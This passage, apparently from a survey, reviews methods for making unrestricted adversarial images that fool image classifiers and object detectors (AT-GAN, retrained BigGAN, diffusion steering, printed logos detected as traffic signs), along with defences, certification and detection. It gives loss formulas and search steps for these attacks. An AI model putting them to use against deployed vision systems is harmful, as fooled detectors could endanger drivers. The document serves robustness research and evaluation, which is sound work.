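AT-GAN, by Wang and colleagues, needs no photograph. It starts with a finished class-conditional generator and makes a second copy, G_attack, which it trains to minimise

α·H(f(G_attack(z, y)), y_target) + β·‖G_original(z, y) + ρ − G_attack(z, y)‖

where H is the cross-entropy and ρ is a small random noise. The first term rewards the wrong answer from the classifier, and the second keeps each image close to what the original generator makes from the same code. After this training, any random code should give an adversarial image without a search.

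On one MNIST classifier, replacing ordinary training with adversarial training on PGD examples cut PGD's success rate from 100% to 5.9%. It did little against either generator, with AT-GAN's success rate falling from 98.7% to 91.4% and the 2018 search's rising from 82.0% to 84.6%. AT-GAN made 1,000 images in 0.2 seconds, while the 2018 search took at least 2.5 minutes.

Wang and colleagues assume that the images keep their intended labels and report no human check. Some of the 91.4% could be images that changed class, or digits that the original generator had already generated badly.

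They also try to prove that the adversarial images follow nearly the same distribution as real ones. The proof assumes that each adversarial image is close to its original, but this doesn't imply its conclusion that the two distributions have nearly the same density everywhere. If a generator's images lie on a thin surface in pixel space, a tiny shift can move all of them off it, leaving the two distributions with no overlap. Reaching the limit in the theorem also wouldn't help an attacker much, because a copy identical to the original generator would fool the classifier no more often than the original does.

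In *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019) also retrain a generator, but rely on a discriminator to keep the images realistic. Their attack loss for an image with intended label y is the classifier's score for y minus its highest score for any other class, so it is negative when the attack works.

Adding the attack loss to the ordinary GAN loss from the start of training went badly. The gradients of the two losses came to point in almost opposite directions, so progress on one undid progress on the other. Dunn and colleagues reduced the conflict in three ways. They began with a finished GAN, used the attack loss in only a random share of the training steps, and replaced the sum of the losses with a product:

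s(l_GAN) · s(l_attack), where s(l) = 1 + e^l if l ≤ 0 and 2 + l otherwise

The function s flattens once a loss is low enough. At an attack loss of 3 its slope is 1, so progress toward fooling the classifier counts fully. At −3 its slope is 0.05, so the generator gains almost nothing by making the classifier mislabel an image more strongly.

Dunn and colleagues asked people to label images made to attack Kolter and Wong's certified MNIST classifier. Among images that fooled the classifier, 80% of the labels matched the intended digit. Dunn and colleagues call this roughly comparable to the 88.8% in the 2018 study, but that study took a majority vote of five people for each image, so the two figures don't show which attack better preserves the intended label.

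They also tested the GAN before training it to attack. It fooled the classifier much less often, and only 66% of the images that did so kept their intended label, so about a third of the apparent errors came from the generator. Training against the classifier increased both the number of fooling images and the share whose intended label people confirmed. A stricter check can change a result far more. Dunn and colleagues describe an earlier attack by Sharif and colleagues whose success rate on MNIST fell from 8.34% to 0.83% when only digits that people could probably read were counted.

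The method also works on ImageNet, where Dunn and colleagues retrained BigGAN against the ResNet-152 classifier. Within 40 training steps, the generated images fooled the classifier more than 99% of the time when any wrong class counted. When the classifier had to choose a specific wrong class, about 100 steps were typically enough to fool it with over 10% of images. But the Inception Score usually dropped from 70 to about 12, a severe loss of quality, and nobody checked whether the images matched their labels. Many may not clearly show their intended class, so 99% is an upper limit on the share that are true adversarial examples.

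### Logos that a detector reports as traffic signs

An object detector finds and labels objects in a scene, and it should ignore objects outside its list of classes. In *Synthesizing Unrestricted False Positive Adversarial Objects Using Generative Models*, Kotuliak, Schönborn and Dan (2020) search for company logos that detectors report as traffic signs. They use an existing logo-generating GAN without further training. The GAN doesn't need to be trained on traffic signs, because a successful image doesn't show one.

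The search pastes the logo into a street scene and follows the detector's gradient back to the latent code. Its loss rewards the detector for finding the chosen kind of sign in any of the regions it examines. A second term keeps the code ordinary. It treats the code's coordinates as draws from one normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and penalises their distance from N(0,1):

log(1/σ) + (σ² + μ²)/2 − 1/2

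Without this penalty, the logos were visibly worse. The penalty is 0.81 if the coordinates have twice the usual spread, but it barely rises when a single coordinate is extreme. In a code of 128 coordinates, moving one to 6 while the others keep a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 gives a penalty of only about 0.017. The L1 term in the 2018 attack limits each coordinate separately and would penalise such a move much more clearly.

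The search had up to 2,000 steps to reach a stable detection. It succeeded in 67% of attempts against one Faster R-CNN detector and 76% against another, but in only 5% against SSD, a faster but less accurate design. Logos made to fool one Faster R-CNN detector also fooled the other 51% to 64% of the time, so the attacker doesn't always need the exact model.

Kotuliak and colleagues then printed nine logos at 20 by 20 cm and photographed them from six positions. The Faster R-CNN detectors classified most of them as signs, often with more than 90% confidence, while two ordinary logos caused no detections. Two controls are too few to estimate the normal rate of false alarms.

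They did not ask people what the logos showed. "Not a traffic sign" is a broad label, so most logos will fit it. But the search favours logos with features of signs, and one with a red triangular border might fool a driver too. A tester could show people the logos briefly, at roadside size, and ask whether they saw a sign.

### Steering a diffusion model

A diffusion model makes an image in many small steps, which lets an attacker influence the image while it forms. Training mixes a photograph x_0 with Gaussian noise ε:

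x_t = √a_t · x_0 + √(1 − a_t) · ε

where a_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise level t rises. A network learns to predict the noise from x_t. To make a new image, the model starts with pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step.

The predicted noise also gives the direction in which the image becomes more probable, ∇ log p_t(x_t), where p_t is the density of photographs with that much noise. Classifier guidance adds a second direction. By Bayes' rule,

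∇ log p(x | label) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(label | x)

so adding a classifier's gradient steers the model towards images with a chosen label. Ordinarily both parts aim at the same class. An attacker instead asks the diffusion model for the source class and uses the target classifier's gradient for the wrong one:

∇ log p_t(x_t | y_source) + s · ∇ log f(y_target | x_t)

The number s sets how strongly the classifier influences sampling. If both gradients were correct at every noise level, the process would draw images with density proportional to p(x | y_source) · f(y_target | x)^s. Such images are plausible for the source class, but the classifier tends to mislabel them as the target class.

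Suppose an image is a single number, the source class follows N(0,1), and log f(y_target | x) rises by 1 for each unit of x. With s = 1, the steered values follow N(1,1), and with s = 3 they follow N(3,1). A search that only maximised f would push x to the end of its range, whereas the diffusion model's own gradient stops the drift. But at s = 3, the average steered value is one that the source class almost never produces. The attacker therefore has to balance fooling the classifier against staying legitimate, as λ1 does in the 2018 loss. (A real log-probability can't exceed zero, so its slope flattens once the classifier is confident, and the shift is smaller.)

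Early in the process, the classifier's gradient is of little use because the classifier learned from clean images. At a_t = 0.1, the photograph's weight in the mixture is 0.32 and the noise's is 0.95. The attacker can estimate the clean image first,

x̂_0 = (x_t − √(1 − a_t) · ε̂) / √a_t

where ε̂ is the predicted noise, and run the classifier on that. The early estimates are blurry, so their gradients are still unreliable. Steering only in the later steps avoids this and is more likely to preserve the label, since the object's overall shape is already settled. It also leaves less room to find an error.

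The same method can start from a photograph. The attacker adds a moderate amount of noise to it and then steers the denoising. More noise allows larger changes but preserves less of the original. Either way, an attack with 50 steps runs the diffusion network at least 50 times per image, while AT-GAN runs its generator once. But the attacker can use an already trained diffusion model of ImageNet classes without retraining it. Retraining badly damaged BigGAN's images.

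Images made by steering still need their labels checked, because drawing the target object is one of the easiest ways to raise an accurate classifier's probability for the target class. The image may also show both objects, such as a teddy bear on a pizza, and then either label is defensible. Using a diffusion model doesn't guarantee correct labels either. In the genetic search by Maryam and colleagues, the diffusion model's house numbers almost never passed the label check.

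### Access, cost, realism and variety

In the table, an asterisk marks a figure that is not comparable with the others in its column. Costs exclude training.

| Attack | Access to the classifier | Cost per image | Human test of realism | Source of variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Gradients | At least 0.15 seconds | 21.8% chosen over a real digit | Random codes |
| Zhao and colleagues | Labels | About 800,000 queries* | 71–88% "looks handwritten"* | Given photographs |
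| Na and colleagues | Top label | Up to 20,000 queries* | None | Pairs of photographs |
| Xiao and colleagues | Gradients or answers, in training only | Under 0.00001 seconds* | 49.4% chosen over the original* | Given photographs |
| AT-GAN | Gradients, in training only | 0.0002 seconds | None | Random codes |
| Dunn and colleagues | Gradients, in training only | One generator pass* | 24% chosen over a real digit | Random codes |
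| Kotuliak and colleagues | Gradients | Up to 2,000 steps* | None | Random codes |
| Steered diffusion | Gradients | One network run or more per step* | Depends on s | Random noise or photographs |

The times for AT-GAN and the 2018 search come from the same test on the same hardware. The 24% and 21.8% come from similar tasks with different workers, so the two-point gap means little. Xiao and colleagues' 49.4% is much higher mainly because their images are photographs with tiny changes. Of the research teams in the table, only Song and colleagues and Dunn and colleagues had people label the adversarial images, and Dunn and colleagues did so only on MNIST.

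Training a generator saves time over a search only if the tester needs many images. AT-GAN saves about 0.15 seconds per image over the 2018 search, so if its extra training took an hour, it would need to generate about 24,000 images to make up for that hour. The generator must also be retrained for each new target classifier, whereas a search can start immediately.

Speed also doesn't guarantee variety. AT-GAN's images should remain about as varied as the original generator's, because its loss keeps each one close to the image the original generator makes from the same code. Wang and colleagues support this with t-SNE plots in which the digit classes stay apart, but the classes would also stay apart if the generator made only one picture of each digit. Dunn and colleagues' generators have no such constraint, and they produced no images with the intended label 0 that the classifier labeled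 1. A tester can compare the average distance between pairs of adversarial images of one class with the same average for the original generator. A much smaller average for the adversarial images would mean that the attack keeps producing the same few errors.

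## Training and certifying classifiers against generated examples

Song and colleagues (2018) attacked classifiers trained on PGD examples. A NeurIPS reviewer of their paper thought it more natural to train on the generated examples themselves. Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues tried this in *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training* (2021). Their classifiers got slightly worse on ordinary images when trained on images from the 2018 attack, but slightly better when trained on images from their own StyleGAN-based attack.

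### Training on generated images

The table compares each classifier before and after training on generated examples. The figures are accuracies, except that object detection uses average precision.

| Task | Generator | Ordinary images, before | After | Adversarial images, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | AC-GAN | 99.5% | 98.2% | 12.8% | 84.5% |
| SVHN | AC-GAN | 97.8% | 96.4% | 14.9% | 86.4% |
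| CelebA | AC-GAN | 98.0% | 96.9% | 16.2% | 85.9% |
| LSUN scenes | StyleGAN | 88.9% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 78.4% |
| CelebA-HQ faces | StyleGAN | 95.7% | 96.2% | 0.0% | 83.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | StyleGAN | 96.1% | 96.5% | 0.0% | 76.4% |
| Segmentation | SPADE | 67.9% | 69.1% | 2.7% | 60.2% |
| Object detection | SPADE | 39.0% | 40.2% | 2.0% | 33.7% |

The drop on MNIST looks small, but it more than triples the error rate, from 0.5% to 1.8%.

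StyleGAN offers more places to intervene than an AC-GAN. A small network first turns the latent code into an intermediate vector, and each layer of the generator derives its own style variables from that vector. In a generator of bedrooms, the styles of the first layers set the camera's viewpoint, the middle ones choose the furniture, and the last ones set colours and materials. Each layer also adds random noise, which affects only fine detail. Poursaeed and colleagues search over the style variables y and the noise variables η in place of the latent code:

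1. Generate an image g(y, η) from a random code.
2. Move the style variables, the noise variables or both a fixed step towards the class ℓ that the classifier F considers least likely. For the styles, the step is y ← y − ε · sign(∇_y J(F(g(y, η)), ℓ)), where J is the classification loss.
3. Stop as soon as F makes a mistake, and discard the image if this takes more than about ten steps.
4. Train F on equal numbers of ordinary and adversarial images, and keep searching against the updated F.

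During training, each search changes only a few neighbouring layers, so some images differ in composition and others only in colour or texture. With the published step size of 0.004, ten steps can't move any style variable by more than 0.04. Fooling the original classifiers took an average of 7 to 9 steps with styles and 4 to 6 with noise, so the step limit probably excludes many of the style-based images. For segmentation and detection, the search changes similar variables in SPADE, a generator that creates a scene from a map of where each object goes.

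Three workers labelled each of 4,800 adversarial LSUN images, and the majority vote matched the intended label for 99.2% of them (98.7% for style changes and 99.7% for noise changes). Poursaeed and colleagues reject an earlier suggestion by Gowal and colleagues that coarse changes might alter the label. They give sex as an example of a label that survives such changes, but nobody checked this by labelling the altered faces, where the label is most at risk.

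The improvements on ordinary images range from 0.4 to 1.2 points. A classifier of cars and cats also improved by 0.5 points on LSUN and 0.6 on ImageNet, which it had not trained on. Confirming gains this small takes several training runs, and the tables don't show how much results vary between runs.

The zeros in the table follow from the method, because the search continues until the original classifier errs. The 78.4% is harder to interpret. If the test images came from attacks on the original classifier, the figure shows only that the retrained classifier no longer makes the same mistakes. A tester should run a new search against the retrained classifier and report how many steps each success takes.

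### Attacks that were not part of training

Poursaeed and colleagues also tested their LSUN classifier on attacks it had not been trained on, alongside classifiers trained with other methods, including AdvProp, which trains on perturbed images but normalises them separately from ordinary ones. Spatial attacks shift parts of the image, and perceptual attacks keep the altered image close to the original under a learned measure of visual similarity.

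| Training | Ordinary | Generated | PGD | Spatial | Recolouring | Perceptual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN examples | 89.5% | 78.4% | 39.4% | 47.8% | 52.3% | 28.9% |
| PGD | 81.2% | 6.3% | 56.7% | 5.1% | 37.9% | 2.8% |
| AdvProp | 89.4% | 7.8% | 57.6% | 6.0% | 38.5% | 3.5% |
| Spatial | 76.3% | 5.4% | 3.1% | 66.0% | 4.1% | 2.2% |
| Recolouring | 88.6% | 4.7% | 7.3% | 0.4% | 60.7% | 1.7% |
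| Perceptual | 72.4% | 18.3% | 40.1% | 46.3% | 42.5% | 30.1% |

Training on one narrow attack gave little protection against most others. Training on StyleGAN examples gave broader protection, and only perceptual training came close. The paper reports 42.1% and 36.5% for these two methods on unseen attacks, but each average covers a different set of attacks. On the three attacks that neither method trained on (PGD, spatial and recolouring), the means are 46.5% and 43.0%. The methods differ more on ordinary images, where perceptual training lowered accuracy by about 17 points.

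The comparison has no row for the original classifier, so it doesn't show how much of the 39.4% against PGD came from the training. The result would be more convincing if it were tested with a stronger attack designed for this classifier.

### Why wrong labels do harm

Poursaeed and colleagues suggest that the AC-GAN examples hurt because the 2018 attack makes two classifiers disagree, which lowers image quality. But the published MNIST settings give the auxiliary classifier no weight in the search. If they used those settings, their explanation can't account for the loss on MNIST, which was as large as on the other datasets. Wrong labels are a more likely cause, though nobody has tested this directly.

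Selecting images where the classifier disagrees with the requested class also selects the generator's mistakes. Suppose the generator draws the wrong digit in 1% of images, and the classifier reads those digits correctly but misclassifies 1% of the rest. If the requested class is used as the label, only 1% of all the images are labeled wrongly, but about half of the selected ones are. If training then cuts the classifier's error rate to 0.1% and leaves the generator unchanged, about 91% of the selected images have wrong labels. The selected examples therefore become less reliable as the classifier improves.

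In the 2018 study, people rejected the intended label for about 15% of the targeted MNIST images. If half of each training batch were such images, about 7% of its labels would be wrong or meaningless. These bad labels would be concentrated among unusual images, where there are few real examples to outweigh them. Suppose a region of image space contains 20 real nines and 30 generated nines labelled "four". A classifier that can't tell the two groups apart minimises its loss by giving "four" a probability of 0.6, and so gets all 20 real nines wrong.

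Correctly labelled images can also harm training if they are too hard. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that adversarial training fits hard examples only by memorising them, which lowers robustness. Removing them helped adversarial training more than ordinary training, but finding the best cut-off for difficulty is intractable. The hard examples came from ordinary datasets, so the result supports filtering generated images but doesn't show how strict the filter should be.

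The step limit in the StyleGAN method is one such filter, since an image that needs only a few small changes has probably kept its class. The limit isn't enough on its own, because Poursaeed and colleagues also limited the steps for ordinary pixel perturbations, and accuracy on clean images still fell. A tester could separate the effect of wrong labels from that of poor image quality by having people relabel a set of AC-GAN examples, then training one classifier on the intended labels and another on the corrected ones.

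### Diffusion models in training and testing

Newer work also uses generated images as extra training data without first selecting the ones a classifier gets wrong, so label errors are about as rare as the generator's mistakes. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) combines such images from a diffusion model with adversarial training on small perturbations. It also trains the classifier's internal features to align with the diffusion model's. Using both consistently improved robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and the diffusion model adds no overhead after training. The main test was AutoAttack, a standard set of perturbation attacks, so the gains don't show how the classifiers would handle unrestricted adversarial examples.

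For testing, *NatADiff* (2025) steers a diffusion model towards images that a classifier mislabels. While steering, it randomly augments the image before the classifier processes it. A pattern that works only at exact pixel positions fails under these changes, so the steering has to change what the image shows. The augmentations made the images much more likely to fool other classifiers and left the success rate against the original one about the same. They also added slightly more artefacts, but made the images more similar to those in ImageNet-A, a collection of real photographs that classifiers tend to mislabel.

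This makes the images more useful for finding errors that might occur in practice, though people still need to check their labels.

### Guarantees over latent codes

Training can make errors rarer but can't rule them out. A guarantee over latent codes is a proof that the classifier gives the same answer for every image the generator makes from some region of codes.

The simplest proof that a classifier's label stays the same for nearby codes uses a limit on how fast its scores can change. Let M(z) be the classifier's score for the intended class minus its highest score for any other class, on the image generated from code z. If M changes by at most L per unit of distance between codes, the label is the same for every code within M(z)/L of z. With M(z) = 3 and L = 10, that distance is 0.3. Two random codes of 128 coordinates are typically about 16 apart, so one such proof covers very little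 of what the generator can make.

Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020), in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, certify properties of the images generated from codes on a straight line between two codes. In their main example, an encoder finds codes for a photograph of a head and for its mirror image, and the codes in between produce the head at intermediate angles. They aim to prove that an "is bald" classifier gives the same answer at every angle.

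Methods that enclose all these images in one convex set fail, because such a set must also contain the pixel-by-pixel average of the two endpoints. That average looks like a double exposure, which the classifier may label as anything. Mirman and colleagues instead follow the line through the network. A layer of piecewise-linear units bends a straight line into several straight pieces, which a program can track exactly. The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of layers, so their method, ApproxLine, replaces some groups of short neighbouring pieces with boxes that contain them. The result is less precise but still correct, and the method can handle networks with nearly 100,000 units.

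ApproxLine can also bound the share of a line that a classifier assigns to a given class. In an example from the paper, a box contains 60% of the line, and the classifier assigns every point in the box to the first class. The remaining 40% is a straight segment that crosses the decision boundary. The simplest bounds on the first class's share are therefore 60% and 100%, and measuring where the segment crosses the boundary gives the exact share.

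Sampling takes less computation and covers the generator's whole output, but it gives weaker assurance. If the classifier makes no errors on images generated from 3,000 random codes, a tester can be 95% confident that its error rate on such images is below about 0.1%, but a search may still find any remaining errors.

A guarantee over latent codes doesn't cover images that the generator can't make. A generator with 128 inputs can only make images on a surface of at most 128 dimensions within the 784-dimensional space of MNIST images, so almost any change to individual pixels, even a tiny one, produces an image off that surface. Fawzi and colleagues distinguish the distance from an image to the nearest generated image that the classifier labels differently from the distance to the nearest image of any kind that it labels differently. The second distance can't be larger than the first and may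 be much smaller, so a classifier with a perfect guarantee over the generator's images could still fail on a slightly perturbed copy of one.

*Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) includes this limit in its definition of global robustness, which applies only relative to a given set of generators, one for each class. The definition also allows for the possibility that a generator produces an unrealistic image. As evidence that nearby codes give similar images, the paper shows that images usually change gradually along a random walk through the codes. But gradual changes can still add up to a different class, and a classifier guaranteed to give the same answer throughout would then be wrong on some of the images.

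Guarantees against small pixel changes do not necessarily extend to generated examples. Yoon and colleagues tested GOOD, a detector of unfamiliar images trained with provable bounds against such changes. Its AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 images from house numbers was 0.943 on the ordinary test set, but fell to 0.515, close to chance, when they searched a generator's codes for images that fool it.

### Using a GAN to detect adversarial inputs

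A system can also refuse to classify suspicious images. Wang, Miller and Kesidis (2022), in *Anomaly Detection of Adversarial Examples using Class-conditional Generative Adversarial Networks*, do this with an AC-GAN trained on ordinary images. The density-ratio argument doesn't support their starting claim that a good discriminator gives a low score to any image from outside the training distribution. In their own results, the plain GAN method works poorly on perturbed images.

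A slightly altered six is still a plausible digit, so a discriminator that judges only whether an image looks real has little to detect. If the target classifier labels it "seven", however, the image is not a plausible seven. Wang and colleagues therefore take the target classifier's answer ĉ and compute

S = log D(x) + log c(ĉ | x)

where c is the auxiliary classifier, and flag the image if S is low. Suppose a normal seven has D = 0.6 and c = 0.95, which gives S = −0.56. An altered six might have D = 0.5 and c = 0.02, which gives S = −4.61. Nearly all of the difference comes from the auxiliary classifier.

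They report the area under the detection curve for false-alarm rates up to 20%. Dividing that area by 0.2 gives the average share of attacked images detected over this range. Random guessing would give 10%. The table shows this share for Carlini–Wagner attacks, which optimise each perturbation. The attacks were run until the classifier was over 90% confident in the wrong class.

| Detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet |
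|---|---|---|---|
| f-AnoGAN (GAN without classes) | 49% | 29% | 29% |
| ADA (models the classifier's internal layers) | 86% | 80% | 66% |
| AC-GAN, reconstruction error | 76% | 9% | Not tested |
| AC-GAN, discriminator and auxiliary classifier | 96% | 94% | 77% |

Reconstruction failed on CIFAR-10 because the generator couldn't reproduce even ordinary images. It also took 12.9 seconds per image there, compared with 0.002 seconds for the discriminator.

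The improvement over f-AnoGAN may have little to do with GANs. Any independently trained second classifier would often disagree with the first on a perturbed image, and the table doesn't include one as a control. Comparing the AC-GAN's score with the output of an ordinary second classifier would test this.

Wang and colleagues tested only perturbations, but the same score might catch some of the 2018 attack's images. On SVHN and CelebA, that attack favors images that the auxiliary classifier assigns to the source class and the target classifier assigns to another. A detector with a similar auxiliary classifier checks for this disagreement. An attacker who knew about the detector would have to fool both classifiers.

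Wang and colleagues tested an attacker who knows the detector. With no limit on the size of the perturbation, every image got past both the classifier and the detector, though this took larger changes than fooling the classifier alone. In this test, the detector's false-alarm rate on ordinary images was 14%. The attack's formula, as printed, has a sign error, so it lowers D and c, which makes detection more likely. The reported successes suggest that the code was correct, but anyone repeating the test should check the sign.

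Results against attackers who know the defence also need independent confirmation. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose developers had tried to test them against such attackers. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote that progress was still slow even on small perturbations, and that evaluations lacking rigour often hindered it.

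### The bird-or-bicycle contest

In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) proposed a public contest to provide such independent tests. Defenders would submit a model that classifies an image as a bird or a bicycle, or abstains, and publish its code and weights. Attackers could submit any image, from any source. They would break the defence if the model classified one clear picture of a bird as a bicycle, or the reverse. The first defence to remain unbroken for 90 days would win half the prize pool.

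To prevent models from always abstaining, the rules required them to classify at least 80% of a private set of ordinary images, with no mistakes. A model could abstain on any attack image, so a defence could succeed by recognising unfamiliar inputs even if it could not classify them correctly.

The contest's label check was much stricter than the majority vote in the 2018 study. At least three people would judge each image, and all of them had to be certain that it showed one class and not the other. If each of three people independently had a 70% chance of accepting an image, all three would accept it only 34% of the time. The object had to fill at least half of the image, with no part hidden or cut off. Toys and paintings didn't count, but photorealistic renderings did, so a convincing generated image could qualify. Defenders could appeal against an accepted image, and a review board would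 re-examine every rejected image before awarding the main prize.

The organisers first ran a warm-up with fixed attacks: two that perturb pixels and one that rotates and shifts the image. They warned that a defence could pass it without being robust. Their example was a few lines of code that add random noise to the image and round the model's outputs to 0 or 1. The code stopped both pixel attacks only because it hid the information they relied on.

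The scoreboard on the project's GitHub page, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, lists a December 2019 entry by Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato with 100% accuracy on every attack when allowed to abstain on 20% of the images. An undefended ImageNet classifier had scored 1.6% on one of the two pixel attacks and 4% on the other. The latter attack had only 100 test images, so a perfect score on it is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3%.

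The full contest seems never to have started. As of April 2020, the organisers were checking the winning warm-up entry and preparing to launch the contest, according to a copy of the project page in Ecosyste.ms' *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*. Good First Issue's listing *openphilanthropy/unrestricted-adversarial-examples*, updated in December 2025, dates the last code change to 17 September 2020.
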